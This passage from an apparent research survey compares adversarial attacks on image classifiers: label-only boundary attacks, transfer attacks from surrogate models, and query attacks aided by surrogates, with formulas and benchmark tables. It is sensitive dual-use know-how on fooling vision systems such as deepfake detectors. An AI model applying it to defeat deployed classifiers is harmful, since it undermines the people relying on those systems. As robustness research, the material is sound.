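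$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right).$$

They derived it for a different attack, but it also describes HSJA's average when the boundary is flat around x_t. An attacker who knew the exact slope along each direction would get q/d instead. With 100 directions and the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour image, the typical cosine is about 0.015 from signs, compared with about 0.02 for NES, which uses scores. A label is therefore nearly as useful as a score at the boundary. The label-only attacker's extra queries go mostly to reaching the boundary and to the binary search that returns the image to it after every step.

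The formula also shows that reducing d raises the typical cosine. QEBA, a 2020 variant of HSJA, draws its random directions from a much smaller space, for example coarse images enlarged to full size or patterns of low-frequency waves. With colour images of 56 by 56 pixels, d falls to 9,408 and the typical cosine rises to about 0.08. This cosine is measured within the smaller space, so the increase helps only if much of the true direction lies there. It probably does, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, a regularity that Bandits and Square Attack also exploit.

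### Geometric shortcuts

HSJA uses v̂ only to choose the direction of its next step. Several later attacks make better use of each boundary point by assuming the boundary is nearly flat around it.

SurFree (2021) and CGBA (2023) search along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle, so if the boundary is a straight line, the semicircle crosses it at the point closest to the original. In the example above, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (7, 1) crosses the boundary at this closest point, (3, 4).

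In a real image, this works only within the flat plane that contains the semicircle, so the choice of plane matters. SurFree picks planes at random and uses no queries to estimate a direction. CGBA estimates the perpendicular as HSJA does and searches the plane that contains it. Its variant CGBA-H suits the more sharply curved boundaries common in targeted attacks.

The Tangent Attack (2021) changes HSJA's third step instead. It draws a semicircle around the boundary point, on the mislabelled side, and moves to the point where a line from the original image is tangent to the semicircle. If the boundary is flat, the next binary search ends closest to the original when it starts from this point on the semicircle.

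### Ray search

Another family of attacks turns the labels into a number that an ordinary optimiser can minimise. For a direction θ, define the distance to the boundary as

$$r(\theta) = \min\big\{\lambda > 0 : f(x + \lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|) \ne y\big\}.$$

In a targeted attack, the condition is that f returns the chosen label t. Binary search along the ray finds r(θ), and the attack searches for the direction with the smallest r. Unlike the label, r changes smoothly with direction, at least where the boundary is smooth.

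OPT (2019) estimates the gradient of r by nudging θ in random directions and remeasuring the distance each time. Liu and colleagues estimate that one accurate measurement takes about 20 queries. Sign-OPT (2020) only checks whether r went up or down, which takes a single query. The attacker checks the label at the current distance along the nudged direction. In the two-value example, the direction (7, 1) has r = 7.07. Nudging it to (7, 2) at the same length gives about (6.8, 1.9), where 3a + 4b is about 28. The target still mislabels this image, so the boundary is closer along the new direction. Sign-OPT then weights the random directions by these signs, much as HSJA does.

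RayS (2020) is an ℓ∞ attack that does not estimate gradients. It searches only directions made of +1s and −1s, because strong ℓ∞ perturbations tend to lie at the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. It starts with all +1s and flips smaller and smaller blocks of signs, as SignHunter does, but keeps a flip only if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

### Momentum and the ranking under ℓ2

Sign-OPT takes plain gradient steps. Xu and colleagues added momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisers. Their attack, ARS-OPT (accelerated random search), uses a running record of past steps to predict where the search is heading, estimates the gradient there, and then updates both the direction and the record. They proved that after T rounds an idealised version comes within a distance proportional to 1/T² of the optimum, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that r is smooth and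 convex, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images and two target models: Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin Transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. The main comparison used no fixed ε and reported the mean ℓ2 distance left after a given number of queries. The table shows untargeted attacks. The suffix "-S" marks the version of ARS-OPT that draws its random directions from images of 56 by 56 pixels.

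| Attack | Smaller search space | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | No | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Tangent Attack | No | 42.2 | 11.7 | 46.7 | 10.5 |
| SurFree | No | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| Sign-OPT | No | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | No | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| QEBA | Yes | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
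| CGBA-H | Yes | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Yes | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

The ranking depends on the query budget. Sign-OPT is last at 2,000 queries on both models, but by 10,000 it has overtaken HSJA, the Tangent Attack and SurFree. SurFree falls in the ranking as the budget grows, probably because it saves queries early by not estimating a direction, while searching random planes brings less and less improvement later.

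Searching a smaller space matters more than any other design choice in the table. On Inception-v4, every attack that does so produces an image at least twice as close to the original after 10,000 queries as any attack that doesn't. CGBA-H's geometry adds little further benefit, since QEBA gets closer without it.

The evidence for momentum is mixed. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT trails Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards, which seems inconsistent with a faster rate of convergence. On Swin, ARS-OPT beats Sign-OPT, especially in targeted attacks, where its mean distance after 20,000 queries is 7.0, compared with 20.0 for Sign-OPT. In the same test, ARS-OPT-S reached 3.8 and QEBA 8.9. Xu and colleagues did not run Sign-OPT in the smaller space, so it is unclear how much of ARS-OPT-S's lead comes from momentum. They also tested versions that take gradients from a surrogate, which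 belong with the surrogate-assisted query attacks, as do CISA and SQBA.

### Sign searches under ℓ∞

RayS needs an accurate distance to the decision boundary for each direction it adopts. ADBA (2025) compares two directions without measuring either distance exactly. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately, tests both results at the same distance from the original image, and reduces that distance until one of them stops fooling the target, which shows that the other flip is better.

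TtBA, also from 2025, belongs to the HSJA family. According to Liu and colleagues, it estimates the perpendicular to the decision boundary and blends it with the current perturbation to get its next direction. It uses a "two-third" rule for updates and checks the boundary's curvature to help the search escape local optima.

Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, makes two changes to ADBA. The first is to the starting direction. DPAttack divides the clean image into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies between them, generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies, and keeps only the signs of that noise. This takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction.

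DPAttack also changes which signs are flipped together. RayS and ADBA divide the image at fixed positions, which breaks up patches of equal sign. DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs as a unit, leaving roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units instead of about 150,000 values. The two changes help much more together than separately. On a vision transformer with a limit of 500 queries, ADBA's start and search succeeded on 75.5% of images. Replacing only the start with DPAttack's gave 77.0%, replacing only the search gave 75.5%, and replacing both gave 85.5%.

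Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that searching by runs is more efficient if the signs of the true gradient form coherent blocks. By their count, an ImageNet gradient has more than 50,000 such blocks, which is an average of at most about three values per block. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the proof.

The main test was an untargeted attack on ResNet-50 using 200 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm. The results for Bounce (2024), another attack that estimates the perpendicular to the decision boundary, are from the better of the two versions tested.

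| Attack | ASR at 100 queries | At 500 | At 1,000 | At 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| Bounce | 16.0% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack fools 33 more images than ADBA with a limit of 100 queries, 8 more with 1,000 and the same number with 5,000. At the largest limit, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeed on every image, so their average query counts of 522, 249 and 180 are directly comparable. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same ε, though on different images. In this easy setting, hiding the scores now raises the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of about two and a half.

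DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image, which is a problem when very few queries are allowed. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries, compared with 9.5% for Bounce. Liu and colleagues chose that size based on its average success rate across the query limits, so the 37% overstates its performance. DPAttack's advantage over ADBA also depends on the target model. At 500 queries, its success rate on DeiT-B, a transformer, was 62.0%, compared with 49.5% for ADBA. On ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, ADBA did better, with 72.5% to DPAttack's 68.0%.

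Changing the norm affects the results more than changing the network. Under ℓ2 with ε = 5, DPAttack succeeded on only 44.5% of images against ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries, though this was still higher than SurFree (26.0%), the Tangent Attack (25.0%) and CGBA (18.0%). At 5,000 queries, DPAttack reached 63.5% and the Tangent Attack 61.5%, a difference of four images. Like SignHunter, DPAttack is weaker under ℓ2 because this budget, spread evenly over all values, allows only about 3 brightness steps per value, compared with nearly 13 under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.05.

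### Targeted attacks and GuidedRay

Sign searches are also harder to use in targeted attacks, because most directions never reach the target label at any distance, whereas almost any direction eventually reaches some wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built directions from the signs of the difference between an original ImageNet image and an image of another class. When the second image belonged to the target class, 10.1% of the directions reached that class, compared with 0.5% when it came from an unrelated class.

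GuidedRay deals with this by generating many candidate directions. It takes one image of the target class, alters it with noise, rotation, cropping or colour changes, and converts each result into a direction of +1s and −1s. It tests each direction with a single query at one distance. Once a test returns the target class, it starts RayS's block-flipping search from that direction.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images per dataset, attacking ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. They measured perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

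| Attack | CIFAR-10, 500 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 500 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.1% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| HSJA | 3.5% | 51.8% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| Tangent Attack | 1.6% | 51.0% | 14.7% | 33.3% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 69.5% | 12.8% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 5.2% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 81.0% | 17.1% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay ranks first throughout, but the order of the other attacks changes. On CIFAR-10, RayS is second at 500 queries and fifth at 5,000. RayS failed completely on ImageNet, partly because it started without the target-class image that the other attacks received. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay still clearly outperforms RayS when RayS gets the same image.

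A large perturbation budget inflates the ImageNet success rates. An ε of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps, almost seven times the usual ℓ∞ budget and easy to see in most photographs. Even so, the best attack failed on about 60% of images. Adding images of the target class helped more than improving the search. With 30 of them, GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%.

### Whether the newest results fit together

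The recent attacks hardly ever meet in the same experiment.

| Attack | Goal | Norm and ε | Main target models | Label-only attacks in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TtBA | Untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50, ViT-B-32 | HSJA, Bounce, RayS, ADBA, DPAttack |
| ARS-OPT | Both | ℓ2, remaining distance | Inception-v4, Swin | HSJA, QEBA, SurFree, Tangent Attack, CGBA-H, Sign-OPT and others |
| DPAttack | Untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05, and ℓ2, 5 | ResNet-50, ViT-B-32 | For ℓ∞: TtBA, HSJA, Bounce, RayS, ADBA. For ℓ2: HSJA, Bounce, SurFree, Tangent Attack, CGBA |
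| GuidedRay | Targeted | ℓ∞, 0.03 and 0.2 | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | HSJA, Tangent Attack, Bounce, Sign-OPT, RayS |

Liu and colleagues' test of TtBA is the only direct comparison among these four. Yuan and colleagues cite TtBA but did not run it, and Xu and colleagues included neither TtBA nor RayS. None of the three papers tests Latent Geometric Chords, another recent label-only attack.

HSJA appears in all three papers, but its results are a poor basis for comparing them. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues' HSJA reached 51.8% in targeted attacks at ε = 0.03 with 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues' HSJA reached only 53.5% with 4,000 queries in untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05, which should be far easier. The networks differed (ResNet-50 and ResNet-18), but that alone is unlikely to explain why the results are so close. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' HSJA also gained almost nothing between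 500 and 5,000 queries. They had tuned its batch size, the number of directions per estimate, so that it could compete at very low query limits, and its settings may not have suited ℓ∞ attacks with higher limits. Their figures for HSJA and Bounce are best read as lower bounds on what those attacks can achieve.

CGBA's rank also varies between studies. Its variant CGBA-H far outperformed SurFree and the Tangent Attack in Xu and colleagues' ℓ2 tests, but Liu and colleagues found that CGBA did worse than both on ResNet-50 from 500 queries onwards.

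For untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, DPAttack has the best results at a few hundred queries or fewer. Above 1,000 queries, the choice between DPAttack, ADBA and RayS matters little on ordinary networks. Under ℓ2, the strongest candidates are QEBA and ARS-OPT-S, but DPAttack has not yet been compared with either. GuidedRay leads in targeted ℓ∞ attacks, and ARS-OPT-S leads in targeted ℓ2 attacks with more than about 5,000 queries. The evidence for each of these leads, except QEBA's, comes from a single paper by the attack's inventors.

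## Attacks that transfer from a surrogate model without queries

Every attack so far depends on the target's answers. A transfer attacker gets none and has to finish the whole perturbation on a surrogate before sending a single image. If J_s is the surrogate's loss, the attack looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J_s(x+\delta,\,y)$$

and succeeds if the target also mislabels x + δ*. The attacker can compute as many surrogate gradients as the hardware allows, but never learns whether any of them helped against the target.

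### Why adversarial examples transfer

Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's losses at the same image. A small step of ℓ2 length ε along g_s changes the target's loss by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s, g_t),$$

so the step helps whenever the cosine is positive. The cosine can be small, since NES succeeds with gradient estimates whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.02. However, NES draws new random directions at every step, so its errors tend to cancel over a long attack. A surrogate's gradient can be wrong in the same way at every step, and the attacker has no feedback to correct it.

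In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure the agreement between two classifiers as the average cosine between their gradients. This measure includes pixels that barely affect the output, so they also reduce each gradient to a map of +1s, −1s and 0s, with 0 for values that have almost no influence. The maps of ordinary classifiers were noisy and agreed only weakly, while the maps of adversarially trained classifiers concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image, even when the architectures differed.

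A shared architecture therefore does not guarantee transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, and the resulting images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. This is partly because the adversarially trained network is hard to fool at all, since even a white-box attack on it succeeded only 32.2% of the time. But transfer from the adversarially trained network to the ordinary one, which is easier to fool, also reached only 5.6%.

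Training data also affects transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 classifiers that separate real images from fakes. Adversarial examples transferred more often between detectors that shared a backbone network or training data. Which of the two mattered more depended on the attack.

### How plain I-FGSM overfits

I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient closely, including the parts that no other model shares. When Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) re-tested both attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, I-FGSM fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images but a VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% and the VGG-16 on 54.6%.

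Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, looked for the overfitting in the surrogate's parameters. They ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and used the second derivative of the loss to estimate how important each parameter was to the resulting adversarial examples. They then deleted the most important 0.5% of parameters and tested the same examples on the surrogate again. This reduced the success rate of an attack that randomly resizes its input from 98.2% to 16.0%, while deleting the least important 0.5% left it unchanged.

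Some of that drop may come from damage to the surrogate itself, because Su and colleagues note that removing important parameters quickly degrades it. The differences between attacks are better evidence, since every attack went through the same procedure. CFM, a stronger targeted method, still succeeded 51.3% of the time after the deletion.

Most remedies change one part of a formula given in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023):

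$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[\,\ell\big(f_s(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big].$$

The attacker can change the optimiser that finds the maximum, the image transformation T, the loss ℓ or the surrogate f_s. Changing one doesn't require changing the others, so attackers can combine these changes, as most recent methods do.

### Momentum and flatter optima

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative method, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

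$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J_s(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J_s(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The decay factor μ is usually 1. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of its entries' absolute values) gives every gradient the same total weight, however steep the loss is at that point.

In an example with a three-value image, the step size α is 2 brightness levels and the momentum decay factor μ is 1. After the first iteration, the momentum is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), and the surrogate's new gradient is (−0.4, −1.0, 0.6).

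| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum so far | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| New gradient | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| New gradient divided by its ℓ1 norm, 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| New momentum | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Step taken by MI-FGSM | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Step taken by I-FGSM | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The two methods differ on the first value, where I-FGSM reverses its earlier step because the latest gradient is negative, while MI-FGSM continues upwards. If the gradient stayed at −0.2 for that value, the momentum would turn negative after three more iterations. A brief reversal, which may be a quirk of the surrogate, therefore doesn't change the direction of MI-FGSM's steps, but a lasting one eventually does.

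Later methods look for a flat maximum of the surrogate's loss. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's with its peaks slightly displaced, a perturbation on a narrow peak of one may miss the peak of the other, while a perturbation on a broad plateau still scores high on both. Variance tuning compares the gradient at the current image with the average gradient in its neighbourhood:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}\big[\nabla J_s(x', y)\big] - \nabla J_s(x, y).$$

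The attack adds V to the gradient before updating the momentum. This sum is the neighbourhood's average gradient in Wang, Ge and colleagues' statement of the method. Each sampled neighbour requires one more pass through the surrogate.

GRA, the gradient relevance attack, also corrects the gradient with those of nearby images, and it penalises values whose gradient sign flips from one iteration to the next. PGN, for penalising gradient norm, builds flatness into the objective by maximising J_s − λ‖∇J_s‖, which favours places where the loss is high and the slope is gentle. Differentiating the penalty would require second derivatives, so PGN approximates them from the difference between two gradients. If v is the unit vector along the current gradient and h a small distance, the resulting update direction is

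$$(1-b)\,\nabla J_s(x) + b\,\nabla J_s(x - h v), \qquad b = \lambda/h.$$

This is a weighted average of the gradient at the current image and the gradient a short way back down the slope.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) questions the sign step, which in effect divides each momentum entry by its own size. A value with weak, erratic momentum therefore moves as far as one with a strong, steady trend. The paper's method never lets a value's scaling factor rise above its earlier minimum, so values move less when their momentum weakens.

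### Transforming the input

DI-FGSM, the diverse-inputs method, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, which makes it harder to exploit one exact alignment with the surrogate's filters. Later attacks average over N transformed copies at every iteration:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x J_s\big(T_j(x_t),\,y\big).$$

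Input-transformation attacks compute a gradient ḡ from altered copies of the image and pass it to the momentum update. Some shift the image, scale its brightness or blend in a little of an image from another class.

SIA, the structure invariant attack, splits the image into random blocks and applies a different transformation to each, for example shifting one and rescaling another. The resulting copies vary much more than copies that are only resized, but the blocks keep their arrangement, so the surrogate can still recognise the object. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SIA was the strongest untargeted transfer attack. A related attack, BSR, shuffles the blocks and rotates them slightly.

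*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduces L2T, which learns which transformations to use instead of fixing them in advance. It assigns a probability to each operation in a pool and samples a combination. After each update of the adversarial example, it adjusts the probabilities to favour operations that help the attack.

Transforming an image before passing it to the surrogate in effect creates a slightly different classifier, so averaging over transformations resembles attacking many models at once. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025) builds on this idea with OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation). OPS creates neighbours of the surrogate by transforming the input and by adding a fixed perturbation to it. At each iteration, it averages the gradients over many transformation-perturbation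 pairs. The paper argues that the target lies in a neighbourhood of the surrogate. This is true of any model if the neighbourhood is large enough, so experiments are needed to establish whether OPS samples the right neighbours.

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) introduces PIA, which distorts the whole image as a change of viewpoint would. It moves each corner by up to 30% of the image's width and height and warps the image to fit. If all four corners moved independently, they would form a parallelogram only about once in 70,000 draws, so simpler distortions such as shifts would almost never occur. PIA therefore chooses at random how many corners to move independently and derives the positions of the others. A variant, PIA-Mix, uses SID to make about half of its transformed copies of the image. SID resizes the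 image at several scales and combines parts of the results.

More flexible distortions did not work better. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ConViT, a transformer, as the target, perspective changes had a success rate of 49.3%, compared with 23.0% for elastic warping, which bends the image freely.

Liang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Every attack used momentum and ran for 10 iterations with ε = 16/255 in ℓ∞. Their published averages include the surrogate, on which every attack succeeds 100% of the time. The averages below exclude the surrogate and separate the other convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2) from the transformers (ViT, LeViT, ConViT and PiT).

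| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 73.4% | 19.0% |
| DI-FGSM | 89.5% | 27.9% |
| SIA | 98.6% | 53.1% |
| BSR | 98.3% | 55.4% |
| SID | 99.1% | 65.1% |
| PIA | 99.3% | 66.4% |
| PIA-Mix | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 82.1% |
| OPS | 99.6% | 86.7% |
| OPS with PIA | 99.7% | 88.5% |

SIA left almost no room for improvement in transfer between these convolutional networks, so all the recent progress is in transfer to transformers. PIA and PIA-Mix, which Liang and colleagues describe as better than the state of the art, are better only than other attacks with a fixed set of transformations. OPS alone beats PIA-Mix by 15 points on transformers, although it needs considerably more computation. Adding PIA to OPS gains less than two points.

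The budget of 16/255 is about twice the 0.03 that is usual for query attacks, and transfer success depends heavily on it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used OPS with a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B on 500 images that every model labelled correctly. The average success rate was 71.9% at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. They argue that large perturbations can fool a model by spoiling the content of the image, even if the surrogate and target share no adversarial direction. At 4/255, OPS was still the best of the seven attacks they tested.

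### Attacking intermediate features

Attacks on intermediate layers try to disrupt a network's general visual features before its last layers turn them into scores specific to that model. They target these features because different networks are more likely to share them.

FIA, the feature importance-aware attack, first finds out which features support the true label. It hides random parts of the clean image many times. For each masked copy, it computes the gradient of the true class's output with respect to each feature φ_k in a chosen layer. The average over the copies gives a weight w_k, and the attack minimises

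$$\sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(x^*).$$

If two features have values of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.3, their weighted sum is 1.3. The attack lowers this sum by weakening the first feature and strengthening the second. A single gradient also contains noise specific to the surrogate. Much of that noise changes from one mask to the next, so averaging gradients over masked copies of the image reduces it.

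NAA, the neuron attribution-based attack, instead measures a neuron's importance by following a path from a reference image to the real image and adding up the neuron's contribution to the output along the way. This can identify neurons that matter even though their gradient at the real image is close to zero. Both attacks depend on the choice of layer, since early layers encode little about the object and late ones are specific to the surrogate.

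### Tuning the surrogate

Another option is to improve the surrogate model instead of the attack. The mildest changes affect only the backward pass. The skip gradient method, for instance, gives more weight to gradients passing through a ResNet's skip connections, which carry information around blocks of layers.

LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves models along the way and attacks them in random order. The high rate keeps the weights moving around a wide region of good solutions, so the saved models make different errors. The Bayesian attack has the same aim but samples the models from a probability distribution over weights. If θ_1 to θ_M are the sampled weights, it maximises

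$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(\theta_m,\,x+\delta,\,y\big).$$

One run of fine-tuning provides the distribution, so the attacker does not have to train M networks from scratch.

The distribution relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate to align the gradient of its score for a class, taken with respect to the input image, with the direction in which images of that class become more common. An attack on this surrogate then pushes the image away from what the class normally looks like, which should affect the output of any competent classifier.

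These three methods need training data. The usual assumption that the surrogate and the target share the same training data probably helps DRA most, because DRA fits the distribution that the target learned.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) argues that attackers should tune the starting perturbation, the attack and the surrogate's weights together, because tuning them separately tends to produce only an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate.

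Choosing a better surrogate can matter more than choosing a better attack algorithm. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues with a perturbation limit of 16/255, OPS fooled a ViT-B 65.0% of the time and a Swin-B 67.2% when computed on a ResNet-50, but 92.8% and 96.6% when computed on a ConvNeXt-B. Plain PGD fooled the ViT-B 3.0% of the time when computed on the ResNet-50 and 71.4% when computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B. Attackers can download such models, so picking one takes less work than developing a new algorithm.

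### Combining several surrogates

A perturbation that fools several different models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The simplest ensemble attacks average the models' predicted probabilities, their losses or their logits, the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With logits z_k(x) and weights w_k, the attacker runs MI-FGSM on the cross-entropy of

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

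An adversarial image can fool an ensemble of surrogate models without fooling every model in it. Suppose the true class leads another class by 4 logits in one model and trails it by 6 in a second. The average margin is −1, so the ensemble mislabels the image even though the first model classifies it correctly. Adaptive methods such as AdaEA adjust each model's weight in the ensemble during the attack to reduce such conflicts.

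CWA, the common weakness attack, searches for perturbations that exploit a flaw shared by all the surrogate models. One part of the method favours flat regions of the loss, and the other favours regions where the models' gradients point in similar directions, so that the models' optima lie close together.

Liang and colleagues also attacked their four transformers using an ensemble of all four convolutional networks as the surrogate. DI-FGSM's average success rate rose from 27.9% with the ResNet-50 alone to 54.0%, slightly more than SIA achieved with one surrogate. PIA-Mix rose from 71.5% to 88.1%, almost the same as OPS with PIA on the ResNet-50 alone. With several suitable surrogates, a simple attack can therefore match one that uses transformations developed several years later but has only one surrogate.

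### Trained generators

The attacks so far optimise a new perturbation for every image. A generator is a second network, G, that learns to produce perturbations. The attacker trains it against the surrogate on a large set of images and afterwards computes

$$x^* = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x + G(x)\big)$$

with a single pass and no gradients. This suits attackers with many images, since the cost lies almost entirely in the training.

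Generators differ mainly in their training loss. CDTP's loss compares the surrogate's outputs on the clean and altered images. Even when trained on paintings or cartoons, its generator can produce perturbations that work on ImageNet photographs. LTP maximises the distance between the two images' features, for the same reason that FIA and NAA target features. A generator can also overfit, but training on thousands of images prevents it from relying on patterns that work on only one photograph.

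### Why a chosen label is much harder

A targeted attack might raise the probability of "piano" to 95% on the surrogate, while the target gives the same image 20% for the true class, 25% for piano and 35% for "organ". This image succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one, because the perturbation moves it out of the true class on both models but makes piano the top label only on the surrogate.

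In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at 16/255, OPS's success rate fell from 71.9% for untargeted attacks to 11.7% for targeted ones, although it reached the chosen label on its surrogate every time. The other six attacks averaged 1.6% or less when targeted, and at 4/255 none exceeded 0.3%. These figures may understate what targeted attacks can achieve, because the paper lists only 10 iterations for its attacks on classifiers, and targeted attacks commonly run for 300.

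Longer runs need a suitable loss. For a chosen label t with predicted probability p_t, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_t, and its derivative with respect to the label's logit z_t is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1.$$

Once the surrogate is 99% confident in the chosen class t, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_t has shrunk to −0.01, although the target model may still give t a low probability. Sign steps ignore this shrinkage, but without MI-FGSM's rescaling, the large early gradients still dominate the momentum. The logit attack avoids the problem by maximising z_t, whose derivative with respect to itself is always 1, so the attack keeps raising z_t long after the surrogate is confident in t.

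Clean feature mixup (CFM) randomly blends the feature maps of ordinary images into those of the adversarial example, so the attack has to produce the chosen label despite competing features. SASD-WS retrains the surrogate towards a flatter loss and scales its weights to imitate an ensemble of pruned networks. Zheng and colleagues found the Bayesian attack strongest among the targeted transfer attacks in their benchmark. M3D, a generator-based attack, trains its generator against two surrogate classifiers and penalises disagreement between them, on the theory that if they disagree widely, the target model may differ from them too.

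RaPA, the random parameter pruning attack, follows from the deletion experiment by Su and colleagues. At each iteration, it switches off a random fraction p of the parameters in the surrogate's linear and normalisation layers, then computes the gradient on what remains. For small p, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2,$$

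where each term in the sum is one parameter's importance. Su and colleagues argue that minimising this spreads importance more evenly. The penalty applies to the total importance and not to its concentration, so the formula alone does not establish that.

Their measurements support it better. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfectly even, RaPA scored 0.08, CFM 0.19 and targeted DI-FGSM 0.32. After the top 0.5% of parameters were deleted, RaPA's examples still fooled the surrogate 64.5% of the time. However, evenness does not fully explain the results. Admix, which blends in images from other classes, scored 0.12, but its examples fooled the surrogate only 29.9% of the time after the deletion, well below the rate for CFM.

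Su and colleagues report that in targeted attacks from convolutional surrogates to transformers, RaPA's average success rate exceeds that of the best earlier method by 11.7 points with a ResNet-50 and 17.5 points with a DenseNet-121. With the ResNet-50, increasing the number of iterations from 300 to 500 and the number of pruned copies per iteration from one to five raised RaPA's average success rate by 15.9 points, but required about eight times as many passes through the surrogate.

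## Attacks that combine a surrogate model with queries

An attacker who can query the target model can test candidate perturbations from the surrogate and drop those that fail, which a transfer attacker cannot do. Some of these attacks use the target's scores, and Zheng and colleagues call this group "combination" attacks. Others use only the predicted label.

### How many queries a surrogate's gradient is worth

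Suppose an attacker who reads scores measures the target's slope along q random, mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. The attacker multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. The sum ĝ is the part of the true gradient g that lies in the space the directions span. With all d perpendicular directions, the squared cosines between them and g would add up to 1. On average each random direction contributes an equal share, 1/d, so

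$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\hat g, g)\big] = \frac{q}{d}.$$

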